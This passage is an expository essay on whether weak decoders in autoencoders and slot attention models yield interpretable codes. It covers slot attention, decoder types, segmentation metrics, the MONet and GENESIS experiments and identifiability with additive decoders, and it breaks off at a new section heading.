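# Weak decoders as a route to interpretable representations, and the limits of the argument

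## Autoencoders, slots and the ways to limit a decoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input by way of a compressed description. Its encoder turns an input $x$, such as an image or a sentence, into a code $z$, which is a vector or a set of vectors. Its decoder turns the code into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both parts together to lower a reconstruction loss. For images this is usually the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$; for text it is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder gives to the actual characters. Training requires no human labels. Researchers are usually interested in the code rather than the copy, and many hope the code will describe the input in terms a person would recognise.

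Consider 64×64-pixel pictures of a white disc on a black background, where only the disc's position changes from one picture to the next. The disc's horizontal position $a$ and vertical position $b$ determine all 4,096 pixel values, so an autoencoder with a two-number code can bring the loss close to zero. The encoder could output $(a, b)$, but it could also output $(a+b,\ a-b)$ or a warped version of the plane, provided that different positions get different codes and the decoder can undo the scrambling. The loss is the same in every case, but only $(a, b)$ has a coordinate that can be labelled "left–right". A code is entangled if it holds the information but mixes the underlying factors, so that recovering them takes computation.

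A low loss is therefore no evidence that the code is readable. Other parts of the design influence which code training produces. Some researchers deliberately keep the decoder weak, arguing that a weak decoder can only use codes that are simply related to the input. Researchers disagree about whether a code that is easy for such a decoder to use is also meaningful to people.

### Limits on the code and limits on the decoder

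A bottleneck is any limit on what passes from the encoder to the decoder. The simplest is a code with few dimensions, such as the two numbers for the disc. Another is noise added to the code before it reaches the decoder. Two codes that differ by less than the noise become hard to tell apart, so the encoder can transmit only coarser distinctions. The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise this way, along with a penalty that keeps the noisy codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution. A designer can also penalize each unit of the code that is switched on.

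Behjati (2024), in *Discovering meaningful units from text sequences*, a thesis on finding word parts in raw strings of characters, combines noise with a charge for active units. Her code is a set of vectors. Each starts from a random draw whose spread she fixes at a value above zero, because training would otherwise shrink the spread to nothing and remove the noise. A gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 then multiplies each vector, and the training objective adds a price for open gates:

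$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda\,L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the expected number of open gates and $\lambda$ sets the price. A long sentence can thus keep many vectors and a short one only a few. In a variant of the objective, the pressure to close gates stops once their number has fallen to a chosen target.

Limits on the decoder restrict what it can compute from the code, but not how rich the code can be. One can give the decoder few layers or narrow ones; Behjati uses a single transformer layer with a single attention head. One can also withhold context, meaning the parts of the input around the piece that the decoder has to produce. If the code consists of several vectors, the decoder can be made to render each one separately and add up the results. Another option is to use a linear decoder.

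Restricting the decoder to a linear map, $\hat{x}=Wz+b_0$, can change the code sharply. A linear decoder maps the midpoint between the codes of two distant disc positions to the average of the two pictures, which has two half-bright discs and no disc in the middle. Two numbers are therefore no longer enough to encode the disc's position, and the code needs something closer to one unit per position. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a linear sum of a few active features, have a linear decoder.

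The literature does not always distinguish the two kinds of limit. *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models* (2020) uses "reconstruction bottlenecks" for both decoders of limited expressiveness and the dimensions of the sampling grid in models that work patch by patch. The distinction matters for working out which limit produced a readable code, since a model such as Behjati's has both.

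### Slot attention

A single vector is an awkward way to represent a scene with several objects, because nothing marks which entries belong to which object. Much of the research on weak decoders instead uses a set of vectors called slots. Each slot is meant to hold one object or, in text, one unit such as a word stem. The standard way to fill the slots is slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. *QASA* (2026) describes slot attention as a mainstream paradigm of recent years.

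The module sits at the end of the encoder, after an ordinary image network has turned the picture into $N$ feature vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$, one for each location, with information about position added. The $K$ slots $s_1,\dots,s_K$ start as random draws from one Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the model learns. The module then repeats the same few operations, three times in training.

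It scores every feature against every slot with a scaled dot product, $M_{ij}=k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)/\sqrt{D}$, where $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a common space of dimension $D$. It converts the scores into shares by a softmax over the slots:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{M_{il}}}.$$

Each feature's shares across the slots add up to one. If there are two slots, and the feature for a patch of a red cube scores 2 with one and 0 with the other, the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12. Slots "compete" in the sense that one slot's share can grow only if the other's shrinks. Ordinary attention normalises over the inputs instead, so each slot's weights are independent of the other slots, and several slots could attend to the same cube. When Locatello and colleagues tried that normalisation, performance fell significantly on both of their tasks.

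Next, each slot collects a weighted mean of the features assigned to it:

$$u_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}A_{lj}}\,v(x_i),$$

with $v$ another learned linear map. Dividing by the total makes this a mean and not a sum, so a slot that covers a large object does not receive a larger update merely for covering more patches. Finally a gated recurrent unit, a small learned network that blends an old state with new information, combines $u_j$ with the slot's previous value, and an optional further network refines the result. Without these learned parts the procedure is close to soft k-means, a classical clustering algorithm. Locatello and colleagues tested such a stripped version on CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with at most six simple solids, and its segmentation score dropped from 98.8% to 75.5%.

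All slots start from the same distribution and share the same parameters, so none of them is "the cube slot" by construction, and one can add slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained with seven slots and tested with eleven on scenes of up to ten objects. For text, Behjati instead gives each slot its own learned starting mean, because real language has far more distinct units than a scene of coloured solids.

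Nothing in these equations is specific to objects. As Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, the module may group by object, by colour or simply by region, depending on its training task. On one of their datasets, it occasionally divided the image into stripes. When the task is reconstruction, the decoder strongly influences the grouping.

### Three decoders for slots

A mixture decoder turns each slot into a complete picture of its own, together with a mask marking where that picture counts, and adds the pictures up:

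$$\hat{x}_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}m_{k,i}\,\hat{x}_{k,i},\qquad m_{k,i}=\frac{e^{\alpha_{k,i}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{\alpha_{l,i}}}.$$

Here $i$ is a pixel, $\hat{x}_{k,i}$ is the colour that the decoder computes for it from slot $k$ alone, and $\alpha_{k,i}$ is the raw mask value from the same slot. If one slot gives red with a normalised mask weight of 0.9 and another gives green with 0.1, the pixel is 90% red and 10% green. Slots interact only through the normalisation of the masks and the sum, so the decoder cannot change one object's colours to suit its neighbour.

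The formula doesn't specify how the decoder draws each slot's picture. The usual choice is the spatial broadcast decoder (Watters, Matthey and colleagues, 2019, *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*), which copies the slot vector to every position of a grid, attaches the position's coordinates and runs a small network over the result. A conventional image decoder starts from a tiny grid and enlarges it in steps, and its filters have no explicit information about their position. With the coordinates supplied, the network can draw the disc from the earlier example with little more than a threshold, making a position white if it lies near $(a,b)$ and black otherwise.

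The term "broadcast decoder" covers decoders of noticeably different strength. In the pure form, the decoder computes each pixel from only the slot vector and the pixel's coordinates. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) uses this form, applying one small network to every position independently, although its decoder reconstructs features from a pretrained vision network instead of pixels. Watters and colleagues use convolutions, which let neighbouring positions influence one another. Locatello and colleagues broadcast to a grid of only 8 by 8 for their CLEVR scenes and then enlarge it.

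An autoregressive decoder produces the input piece by piece, and predicts each piece from the code and the pieces before it:

$$p(x\mid s_1,\dots,s_K)=\prod_{t}p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\,s_1,\dots,s_K).$$

An autoregressive decoder, which predicts each symbol from the ones before it, is the natural form for text. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (Singh, Deng and Ahn, 2021) applied it to image slots in a model named SLATE. A separate small autoencoder first translates each image patch into one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, and a transformer then predicts the symbols in order, with access to all slots at once. During training, the transformer also receives the true preceding symbols, so it can often predict a patch of sky from the sky before it without using the slots. A bypass occurs if the decoder reconstructs well while making little use of the code.

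*Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) decodes its video slots with an autoregressive decoder. *QASA* also lists diffusion decoders, which start from noise and remove it step by step, guided by the slots.

These decoders can't be ranked on a single scale of weakness. Behjati's decoder has only one layer and one head, but it is autoregressive, so it can use the preceding characters. A mixture decoder has no such context, even if the network that renders each slot is deep.

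### What "interpretable" means, and how researchers measure it

Few papers in this area define "interpretable" directly. Most use a computable proxy instead, and the proxy varies by field.

For slots trained on images, the test is whether the slots pick out the objects that human annotators, or the program that rendered the scene, have outlined. The commonest score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). Take every pair of pixels and check whether the true outlines put the two together or apart, and whether the predicted masks do the same. The Rand index (RI) is the proportion of pairs on which they agree. As the survey *Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2024) sets out, the adjustment removes the agreement that a random grouping would reach:

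$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\mathrm{RI}-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]}{\max\mathrm{RI}-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]}.$$

A perfect match gives an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1, and chance gives 0. Most slot papers compute ARI only over pixels that belong to a true object and call the result foreground ARI, or FG-ARI.

Locatello and colleagues' 98.8% is a foreground score, so it leaves out the background. Their models typically spread the background across all the slots instead of giving it a slot of its own, and this did not lower the score. The score also doesn't fall when a mask covers both a cube and a wide area of floor around it. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) calls the measure unreliable for these reasons, but reports it for comparison with earlier work.

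Mean best overlap (mBO) is stricter about outlines. For each true mask $G_k$ it finds the predicted mask $P_j$ with the largest intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover jointly, and averages over the $n$ true masks:

$$\mathrm{mBO}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_j\,\mathrm{IoU}(G_k,P_j).$$

A predicted mask that spills into the background now gets a lower score. One predicted mask can still be the best match for several objects. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) explains that mean IoU prevents this by matching masks one to one.

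These scores can move in opposite directions. In an experiment on synthetic videos in *Dual-State Slot Attention*, changing how slots average their inputs raised ARI with the background included from 53.3 to 71.2 but lowered foreground ARI from 65.5 to 57.6. A score above zero also doesn't prove that a model has found objects. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* includes a baseline that divides every image into regular blocks regardless of its content, and slot attention and SLATE did only about as well as this baseline on the study's difficult synthetic scenes.

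Part of any gap in scores between two decoders may also come from where their masks were read. A mixture decoder outputs masks, but an autoregressive decoder doesn't, so researchers must read them off attention weights, either from the slot attention module or from the decoder's attention over the slots. *Bridging the Gap* found that the decoder's attention gave better scores. Singh, Wu and Ahn (2022), in *Simple Unsupervised Object-Centric Learning for Complex and Naturalistic Videos*, used the module's weights for their own autoregressive model and decoder masks for the mixture models they compared it with, and noted that this favoured the mixture models.

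Slots for text can't be scored by their overlap with outlines, so Behjati compares them with units that linguists or earlier algorithms have identified, such as morphemes, the smallest parts of words that carry meaning. She freezes the trained model and fits a probe, a classifier that predicts the known unit from the slot. Because the slots come in no fixed order, a matching algorithm pairs the predictions with the units. The gates close many slots, so a probe that always predicted "empty" would look accurate. She therefore reports precision and recall for the units that are present.

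A good result from that probe shows that the slot contains the unit, but the slot might also store other information, such as the neighbouring letters and the position in the sentence. Behjati therefore adds a reverse probe, which predicts the slot vector from the known unit. Any other information in the slot makes the vector harder to predict and lowers the score. Together, the two probes test whether the slot and the unit are at the same level of abstraction.

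When researchers generate the data themselves, they know the true factors (position, size, colour) and can check whether each has its own coordinate in the code. Watters and colleagues do this with the mutual information gap. For each factor, they measure how much information each coordinate carries about it and subtract the second-highest value from the highest. They then average these differences over the factors. The disc code $(a+b,\ a-b)$ gets a gap of zero when the positions are spread evenly, because both coordinates carry the same amount of information about $a$, even though a simple rotation would restore $(a,b)$.

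Watters and colleagues encountered this case with images of circles that varied in position. Their broadcast decoder produced codes in which a grid of positions remained almost a perfect grid, but the score still fell whenever the grid lay at an angle to the axes. The score also fails to penalise a code that folds back on itself along the axes. Someone also has to choose which factors count as the true ones. Colour may be described as red, green and blue, or as hue, saturation and brightness, and a code that separates one set will mix the other. Watters and colleagues concluded that no single number can capture the quality of a representation, and they relied heavily on plots.

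Researchers usually have no list of true factors against which to check a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model. Instead, they show a person or another language model the passages on which a feature is most active and ask for a short description. They then test how well the description predicts the feature's activity on passages the describer has not seen. The score depends on the describer as well as the feature, so a feature with a precise but unfamiliar meaning can look like noise.

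## The case for a weak decoder

Behjati and Henderson (2021) argue for a weak decoder in *Inducing Meaningful Units from Character Sequences with Slot Attention*. Their model is an early version of the one in Behjati's thesis and has the same single-layer decoder. For the string "she played basketball", they expected the slots to represent "she", "play", "-ed", "basket" and "-ball". They wrote that a simple decoder forces the slots into "a straightforward relationship to the input, which we expect to be more meaningful". They avoided a powerful decoder because it could decode even low-quality representations, which they considered less meaningful.

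Behjati and Henderson (2023) published a revised version of the model in *Inducing Meaningful Units from Character Sequences with Dynamic Capacity Slot Attention*. The chapter of Behjati's thesis based on that article keeps both sentences almost unchanged and adds a reference to Bowman and colleagues (2015). The chapter's experiments compare ways of initializing the slots and choosing how many vectors to keep, but they don't compare shallow decoders with deep ones, so for text the argument was a reason for a design choice, not an experimental finding.

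More direct evidence on weak decoders comes from experiments with image models from 2019 to 2021, trained mostly on simple synthetic scenes. These experiments help explain why weak decoders were the usual choice for slots before transformer decoders offered an alternative.

### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. Training lowers the reconstruction loss, so it favours codes from which the decoder can rebuild the input.
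2. A weak decoder can compute only simple functions of the code.
3. If training with a weak decoder ends with a low loss, the input must therefore be a simple function of the code.
4. A code with such a simple relation to the input is more likely to be meaningful to people.

Everything up to the simple relation follows almost by definition. Let $f$ be an encoder and $\mathcal{G}$ the set of functions that a decoder can compute. The lowest loss the two can reach together is

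$$L_{\mathcal{G}}(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2 .$$

If a powerful decoder can compute everything a weak one can and more, then $L_{\text{strong}}(f)\le L_{\text{weak}}(f)$ for every encoder $f$. Any code that gives a low loss with the weak decoder also does so with the powerful one, but some codes do so only with the powerful one. Weakening a decoder therefore removes some of the codes that give a low loss and adds none. Whether this helps depends on which codes it removes.

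The reasoning applies only if the loss is low after training. If the decoder is too weak, no code allows a good reconstruction. Training then produces a blurred copy and does not push the encoder to include details that the decoder cannot reproduce.

The encoder must be strong enough to do the untangling that the decoder can't. Behjati and Henderson gave their encoder twice as many layers as the decoder, with four attention heads in each.

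"Simple" here means simple for a particular decoder. The white disc's position $(a,b)$ suits a broadcast decoder but not a linear one, so two weak decoders may favour different codes.

The code most simply related to the input is a copy of it. Even a very weak decoder can rebuild a string from a code that stores one character per slot, but such a code contains no unit larger than a character. Behjati and Henderson closed surplus slots partly to stop the model from passing every character of a short string through its own slot. A model with a weak decoder therefore also needs a bottleneck, or the simplest code may be the raw input.

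The step from "simple" to "meaningful" is of another kind. Nothing in the reconstruction loss refers to people or to what they understand, and Behjati and Henderson say only that they "expect" the connection. Their objection to powerful decoders rests on the same assumption in reverse, since it treats a code that takes a lot of decoding as a code of low quality. (The objection is also distinct from the worry about a bypass, since here the decoder makes full use of a badly organised code.)

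### An example with two bits

Suppose the input is two bits, $a$ and $b$, each set by a separate fair coin toss. The decoder has to return both. It is linear, so it can only multiply the numbers in the code by fixed weights, sum the results and add a constant.

The table gives three possible codes. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they agree.

| $a$ | $b$ | Code $(a,\ b)$ | Code $(a \text{ XOR } b,\ b)$ | Code $(a+b,\ a-b)$ |
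|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |

Each code assigns four different values to the four possible inputs, so none of them loses information. The decoder copies both numbers from $(a,b)$ and makes no error.

From $(a \text{ XOR } b,\ b)$ it can copy $b$ but can't recover $a$. Write $c$ for $a \text{ XOR } b$. Any linear function $h(c,b)$ satisfies

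$$h(0,0)+h(1,1)=h(0,1)+h(1,0),$$

because each side contains each weight once and the constant twice. To return $a$, the function would have to equal 0 at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and equal 1 at the other two points. The left side would then be 0 and the right side 2. The best compromise is the constant 1/2, which misses by 1/2 every time and so has a squared error of 1/4. The decoder would do equally well at guessing $a$ with no code whatever. A slightly stronger decoder has no such trouble, since $a=|c-b|$, and a network with one hidden layer of two units can compute that.

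The linear decoder recovers both bits exactly from $(a+b,\ a-b)$, because half the sum of the two numbers is $a$ and half their difference is $b$. Yet neither number in the code corresponds to a single bit. If the first number is 1, exactly one of the bits is on, but it could be either.

A code of two numbers places the four possible inputs at points in the plane. A linear decoder can recover both bits only if these points form a parallelogram with 00 opposite 11. The code $(a,b)$ gives an upright square, and $(a+b,\ a-b)$ gives a larger square standing on one corner. The XOR code also gives a square, but with 00 opposite 01. Limiting the decoder to linear maps therefore excludes some entangled codes, but it cannot select among the codes that meet the condition, because they all reach zero loss, including infinitely many tilted and stretched ones. If training arrives at $(a,b)$, some other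 part of the design, or chance, must be responsible.

The excluded code can be easy to understand. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are the positions of two light switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, wired so that the lamp is on when the positions differ. The XOR code then consists of the state of the lamp and the position of the lower switch, which would make sense to anyone who uses the stairs. It fails with a linear decoder because the input includes the upper switch but not the lamp. If the input also included the lamp, the XOR code and $(a,b)$ would do equally well, because each would leave the linear decoder unable to reconstruct one of the three quantities, with an error of 1/4.

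### Why objects end up in separate slots

Watters and colleagues designed the spatial broadcast decoder to help separate an object's position from its other features in a code without supervision. In models with several slots, the decoder also tends to separate objects into different slots. Singh and colleagues explain this effect in an appendix to their paper on SLATE, a slot model with a transformer decoder.

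The small network inside a broadcast decoder tends to learn simple functions before more complicated ones. Early in training, the colour it computes is roughly constant over the picture or changes linearly with the coordinates.

A greyscale picture might show a white ball, with pixel value 1.0, and a grey ball, with pixel value 0.5. If each ball has its own slot, the decoder can output 1.0 everywhere for one slot and 0.5 everywhere for the other, and the masks can cut out the balls. Both colour functions are constants, which the network can produce almost from the start of training.

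If one slot has to hold both balls, the colour must be 1.0 at some coordinates and 0.5 at others. For balls of equal size, the best constant is 0.75, which leaves a squared error of 0.0625 on every pixel of both balls. A linear ramp across the picture can reduce the error, but it also shades each ball from one side to the other. The balls also lie in different places in every picture, so the function has to change with the contents of the slot. Separate slots therefore bring the loss down sooner, and the training signal pushes the encoder to group pixels by ball.

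Singh and colleagues discuss only the colours, but the masks favour the same division. A mask can't be constant, because it has to be high on the ball and low elsewhere, but one disc is a simpler function of the coordinates than two discs at independent positions.

This mechanism differs from the one in Behjati and Henderson's argument, which concerns the codes that a decoder can use at all. A broadcast decoder with enough units could eventually learn to draw both balls from one slot, and the explanation only requires that it learns to draw one ball sooner. The decoder is "weak" here partly because it learns complicated pictures slowly. The explanation also concerns regions of even colour, which coincide with objects in simple scenes but often not in photographs.

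Singh and colleagues tested their account by replacing the broadcast decoder in a slot attention model with a powerful convolutional network that drew both the colours and the masks. Individual slots then captured several objects at once, and sometimes one slot captured the whole scene. They showed this only in example pictures, without scores or a count of how often it happened. The new decoder differed in kind as well as capacity, so we can't tell which difference caused the result.

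They described a dilemma for mixture decoders. A weak decoder separates the objects but blurs their details, while an expressive one renders the details but tends to lose the separation. Their solution was to use a transformer decoder.

Another of their experiments suggests that the broadcast decoder was what limited reconstruction. They let each slot gather information from the image through four attention heads instead of one, so that it could describe a complicated object more fully. On Bitmoji, a dataset of cartoon faces, this cut the mean squared error of the model with the transformer decoder from 391 to 136. With the broadcast decoder, the error rose from 394.5 to 410.1, even though the slots could take in more about each face.

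Singh and colleagues warned that in scenes of simple objects, the extra heads may make a slot expressive enough to collect information about several objects, and they kept a single head for three of their simpler datasets. Increasing a slot's capacity may thus undo the separation between objects, much as strengthening the decoder can.

### Reconstruction with true and wrong masks

In *MONet*, Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019) had earlier tested whether a correct division of the scene makes reconstruction easier for a decoder of fixed strength. MONet combines a segmentation network, which produces masks one at a time until they cover the whole picture, with a single VAE that has a broadcast decoder. The VAE runs once for each mask, compressing the masked region into 16 numbers and redrawing it. The reconstruction loss counts errors only inside the mask, so the VAE can draw anything outside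 it.

The design came from Burgess and colleagues' hypothesis that a network of limited capacity would reconstruct a scene with lower error if it worked through the scene element by element. Such a network can handle a cube, a ball and a wall one after the other with the same weights, because the three have some structure in common. If it has to process the whole scene at once, it must deal with all their combinations.

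For the test they supplied the masks themselves instead of letting the model learn them. They built a dataset called Objects Room, which consists of rendered views inside a cubic room with randomly coloured walls and floor. Each view shows one to three objects of random shape, size and colour. Seven true masks mark the floor, the sky, two sections of wall and the three objects. The VAE then trained under one of three conditions:

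- A single mask covered the whole picture, and the other six were empty.
- The seven masks were the true ones for that picture.
- The seven masks were true masks from a different, randomly chosen picture.

True masks gave a clearly lower reconstruction error than the single mask. The model with the single mask produced more blurred objects and sometimes left one out, such as a magenta object in one published example. Masks from other pictures gave the worst reconstructions, with visible edges where the masks cut across the real contents.

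The improvement from seven passes is unlikely to come simply from having seven codes instead of one. The control with the wrong masks also allowed seven passes, yet it did worse than a single mask. In addition, the VAE penalty on informative codes was very similar for the true masks and the single mask, so the better pictures did not come from codes that carried much more information.

Burgess and colleagues inferred that a model could discover the right division by itself, because finding it lowers the loss. With the segmentation network switched on, MONet did learn separate masks for the floor and for each object. A model trained on scenes of one to three objects also segmented scenes with six objects, and scenes with four objects of the same colour on a floor of similar colour. But it put the walls and sky under one mask, and its object masks included some of the shadows. These units are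 easy to recognise, but they don't quite match the true masks. A division that suits the decoder may differ from an annotator's even in a scene this simple.

The test supports the idea that a correct division helps a limited decoder. It can't show that the decoder's limits are the reason, because Burgess and colleagues used the same decoder in all three conditions.

### The GENESIS experiments

Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner varied both the decoder and the size of the code in *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*. They used GENESIS, a model similar to MONet that describes an image as a mixture of components, the GENESIS term for the contents of slots. One set of VAEs produces the masks and another generates what appears inside them. They argued that such a model divides a scene only if something prevents it from reconstructing the whole image as one component.

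The original, asymmetric version of GENESIS draws the components with a broadcast decoder that has four small convolutional layers and an output layer. The researchers compared it with a symmetric version, which uses the same type of larger, gated convolutional networks for the components as for the masks. They trained both versions on three datasets: Multi-dSprites (flat coloured shapes on a plain background), ShapeStacks (rendered piles of blocks) and Objects Room. The code for each component had 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 dimensions in the asymmetric version. It had 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 in the symmetric version, because in early trials that version divided scenes only with small codes. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 90 models, which took about 180 days of computing on a single graphics card.

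The asymmetric version divided images into components at every code size on all three datasets. Its segmentation scores fell only when the code was very small, and then only slightly. Engelcke and colleagues attributed this drop to the lack of detail in the reconstructions.

The symmetric version succeeded only in a narrow range of code sizes. If the code was too large, the model consistently collapsed and reconstructed the whole image as one component, though the reconstructions were not necessarily worse. With smaller codes the model found segments that resembled objects, but with the smallest ones the segmentation deteriorated again.

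To find out why, Engelcke and colleagues took the part that draws the components and trained it alone, so that a single component had to account for the whole picture. GENESIS trains towards a target reconstruction error, which they had set at 0.5655. They recorded how many training steps each network needed to reach the target or, if it had not done so after 500,000 steps, the error it had reached by then. A selection of their results for Multi-dSprites shows the pattern:

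| Dimensions of the code | Broadcast decoder | Larger decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | error 0.5885 | error 0.6008 |
| 8 | error 0.5730 | error 0.5697 |
| 16 | error 0.5697 | error 0.5660 |
| 32 | error 0.5676 | target after 79,000 steps |
| 256 | error 0.5674 | target after 8,000 steps |

The broadcast decoder never reached the target on any dataset at any of the nine code sizes, which ranged from 1 to 256 dimensions. Its error hardly changed beyond 32 dimensions. On ShapeStacks, for example, it was 0.5709 with 32 dimensions and 0.5710 with 256. The larger decoder reached the target on all three datasets once the code had 32 dimensions, and on ShapeStacks it needed only 16.

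These figures explain the collapse. A single component with a broadcast decoder can't meet the target however large its code is, so dividing the picture still improves the result. A single component with the larger decoder and a large code meets the target alone, which removes the benefit of dividing the picture, but a small code restores it. The symmetric version divided images at code sizes of up to eight dimensions, roughly the range where the larger decoder alone remained above 0.5670, though Engelcke and colleagues said only that the two ranges "somewhat" correlate. The shortfall can be small, since on Multi-dSprites the broadcast decoder came within 0.0019 of the target.

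Of these early results, the GENESIS experiments best support the first half of the argument. When the decoder was expressive and the code large, the loss permitted a useless code, and training produced one. A small code also led the model to divide the scene, so a weak decoder is not the only remedy. Engelcke and colleagues concluded that a designer can set the effective limit through either code size or architecture. The broadcast decoder's practical advantage was that it worked with codes of 1 to 256 dimensions, while the larger decoder required the designer to find a suitable size.

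However, the comparison does not isolate the decoder. The symmetric version also had a larger encoder, and its encoder and decoder both used gated layers and batch normalisation, which often speeds up training. Some of the difference could come from these changes. Engelcke and colleagues wrote that the broadcast decoder's structure slows the fall in reconstruction error. This is closer to Singh and colleagues' explanation about the order of learning than to a fixed limit on what the decoder can compute. Which decoder is weaker can also depend on the code, since with a one-dimensional code the broadcast decoder had a slightly lower error than the larger one on two of the three datasets.

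They measured segmentation. A good score means that the masks follow the objects, but it doesn't show how a component's code arranges colour, shape and size. The code could still mix these properties, as in the two-bit example.

Engelcke and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to MONet and other models of the period that learn by reconstruction, but they did not test this. They added that limits on reconstruction seemed sufficient for finding objects provided that the parts of a scene have comparable visual complexity, as they do in the three datasets. In a photograph of a room, however, the walls may be plain and the furniture elaborately patterned. A decoder too weak for a patterned sofa could spread it over several slots, while one strong enough for the sofa might draw several bare walls with a single slot, so no single level of weakness would suit the whole picture. Engelcke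 and colleagues suggested that models for such scenes might need additional cues, such as motion, depth or geometry.

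## The case that the decoder's form matters more than its weakness

Engelcke and colleagues varied how much a decoder could compute. Researchers in identifiability theory have instead studied how a decoder combines its slots. Identifiability guarantees that every model fitting the data recovers the true factors, apart from specified harmless changes, such as reordering the slots. Since 2023, several groups have proved identifiability for slot models without limiting the depth or width of the network that draws each slot.

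### Why reconstruction alone cannot fix the code

Suppose that every image comes from some true factors $z$ through a fixed generator $f$, so that $x=f(z)$. An autoencoder whose encoder inverts $f$ and whose decoder equals $f$ reconstructs every image perfectly. Now choose any invertible map $v$. Let the encoder output $\hat z=v^{-1}(z)$ and let the decoder be $\hat f=f\circ v$, which undoes the remixing before it draws. Then

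$$\hat f(\hat z)=f\big(v(v^{-1}(z))\big)=f(z)=x.$$

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem of remixed latent variables. The code $(a+b,\ a-b)$ for the disc's position was an example. More data would not help, because the remixed model and the original reconstruct every image identically.

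One can make the factors identifiable by restricting the decoder, so that $f\circ v$ falls outside the permitted class unless $v$ is harmless, or by restricting the distribution of the codes. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that requiring the factors to be statistically independent isn't enough if the decoder can be any nonlinear function.

The argument for a weak decoder takes the first way, but a weak decoder may exclude only some of the harmful remixings. An identifiability theorem requires a restriction that excludes all of them.

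### Additive decoders

Lachapelle and colleagues restrict the decoder to a sum with one function for each slot:

$$\hat f(\hat z)=\sum_{k}\hat f^{(k)}(\hat z_k).$$

Each $\hat f^{(k)}$ can be a very large network, as long as it is smooth and gives different pictures for different values of its slot. The restriction is only on how the decoder combines their outputs. It adds them, so no slot can alter what another slot contributes.

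Their theorem assumes that the true generator is also a sum of this kind, that the learned code has as many numbers as there are true factors, and that reconstruction is exact. It also assumes that the factor values seen in training form one connected region, and it adds a condition on curvature. Under these conditions, each learned slot encodes exactly one true slot. For two balls moving in a plane, one slot encodes the first ball's position and the other encodes the second's. Each position may still appear in rotated or warped coordinates, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any single number gives a ball's left–right position.

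The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two slots of one number each. Write the true factors as functions of the learned code, $z_1=v_1(\hat z_1,\hat z_2)$ and $z_2=v_2(\hat z_1,\hat z_2)$. Exact reconstruction then means

$$\hat f^{(1)}(\hat z_1)+\hat f^{(2)}(\hat z_2)=f^{(1)}(v_1)+f^{(2)}(v_2).$$

Differentiate both sides once with respect to $\hat z_1$ and once with respect to $\hat z_2$. The left side vanishes, because neither term contains both numbers. The right side gives

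$$0=f^{(1)\prime}\,\partial_1\partial_2v_1+f^{(1)\prime\prime}\,\partial_1v_1\,\partial_2v_1+f^{(2)\prime}\,\partial_1\partial_2v_2+f^{(2)\prime\prime}\,\partial_1v_2\,\partial_2v_2.$$

The first and second derivatives of $f^{(1)}$ and $f^{(2)}$ are four vectors, each with one entry per pixel value. The curvature condition, which Lachapelle and colleagues call sufficient nonlinearity, requires these vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only if every weight is zero. So $\partial_1v_1\,\partial_2v_1=0$, and at each point the first true factor depends on only one of the learned numbers. The same holds for the second factor, and the two can't depend on the same number because $v$ is invertible. Connectedness prevents the pairing from switching between different parts of the data.

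Larger slots involve more vectors. Two balls with two coordinates each give four first derivatives and six second derivatives. These ten vectors require an image with at least ten values, and a small photograph has thousands.

If the generator is linear, its second derivatives are zero and the argument fails. Lachapelle and colleagues show that any invertible linear remixing then fits equally well, which is why the sum-and-difference code also fit in the two-bit example. A linear decoder is about as weak as a decoder can be and is additive however the code is divided into slots, but additivity identifies nothing on data that such a decoder can reconstruct exactly. The guarantee therefore requires some complexity inside each slot.

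To test the theorem, Lachapelle and colleagues trained autoencoders on 64×64 colour pictures of two balls, some with an additive decoder and others with a non-additive one. They scored how well the best-matching part of the code predicts each ball's position, with 100 as a perfect score, and averaged the scores over ten runs.

| Pictures | Additive decoder | Non-additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Balls move vertically, never both in the upper half | 91.5 | 70.6 |
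| Same models, tested with both balls in the upper half | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Balls move in the plane, positions independent | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Balls move in the plane, positions dependent | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training pictures with very small errors, so the scrambled code could not be identified from the loss. The additive decoder could also draw both balls in the upper half, a combination it had not seen in training, because it had learned each ball's contribution separately. The code had the true number of dimensions throughout, so the comparison is a fair test of the decoder's form. The test is also easy, because there are only two balls and, in the planar pictures, neither ever hides part of the other.

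### One slot per pixel

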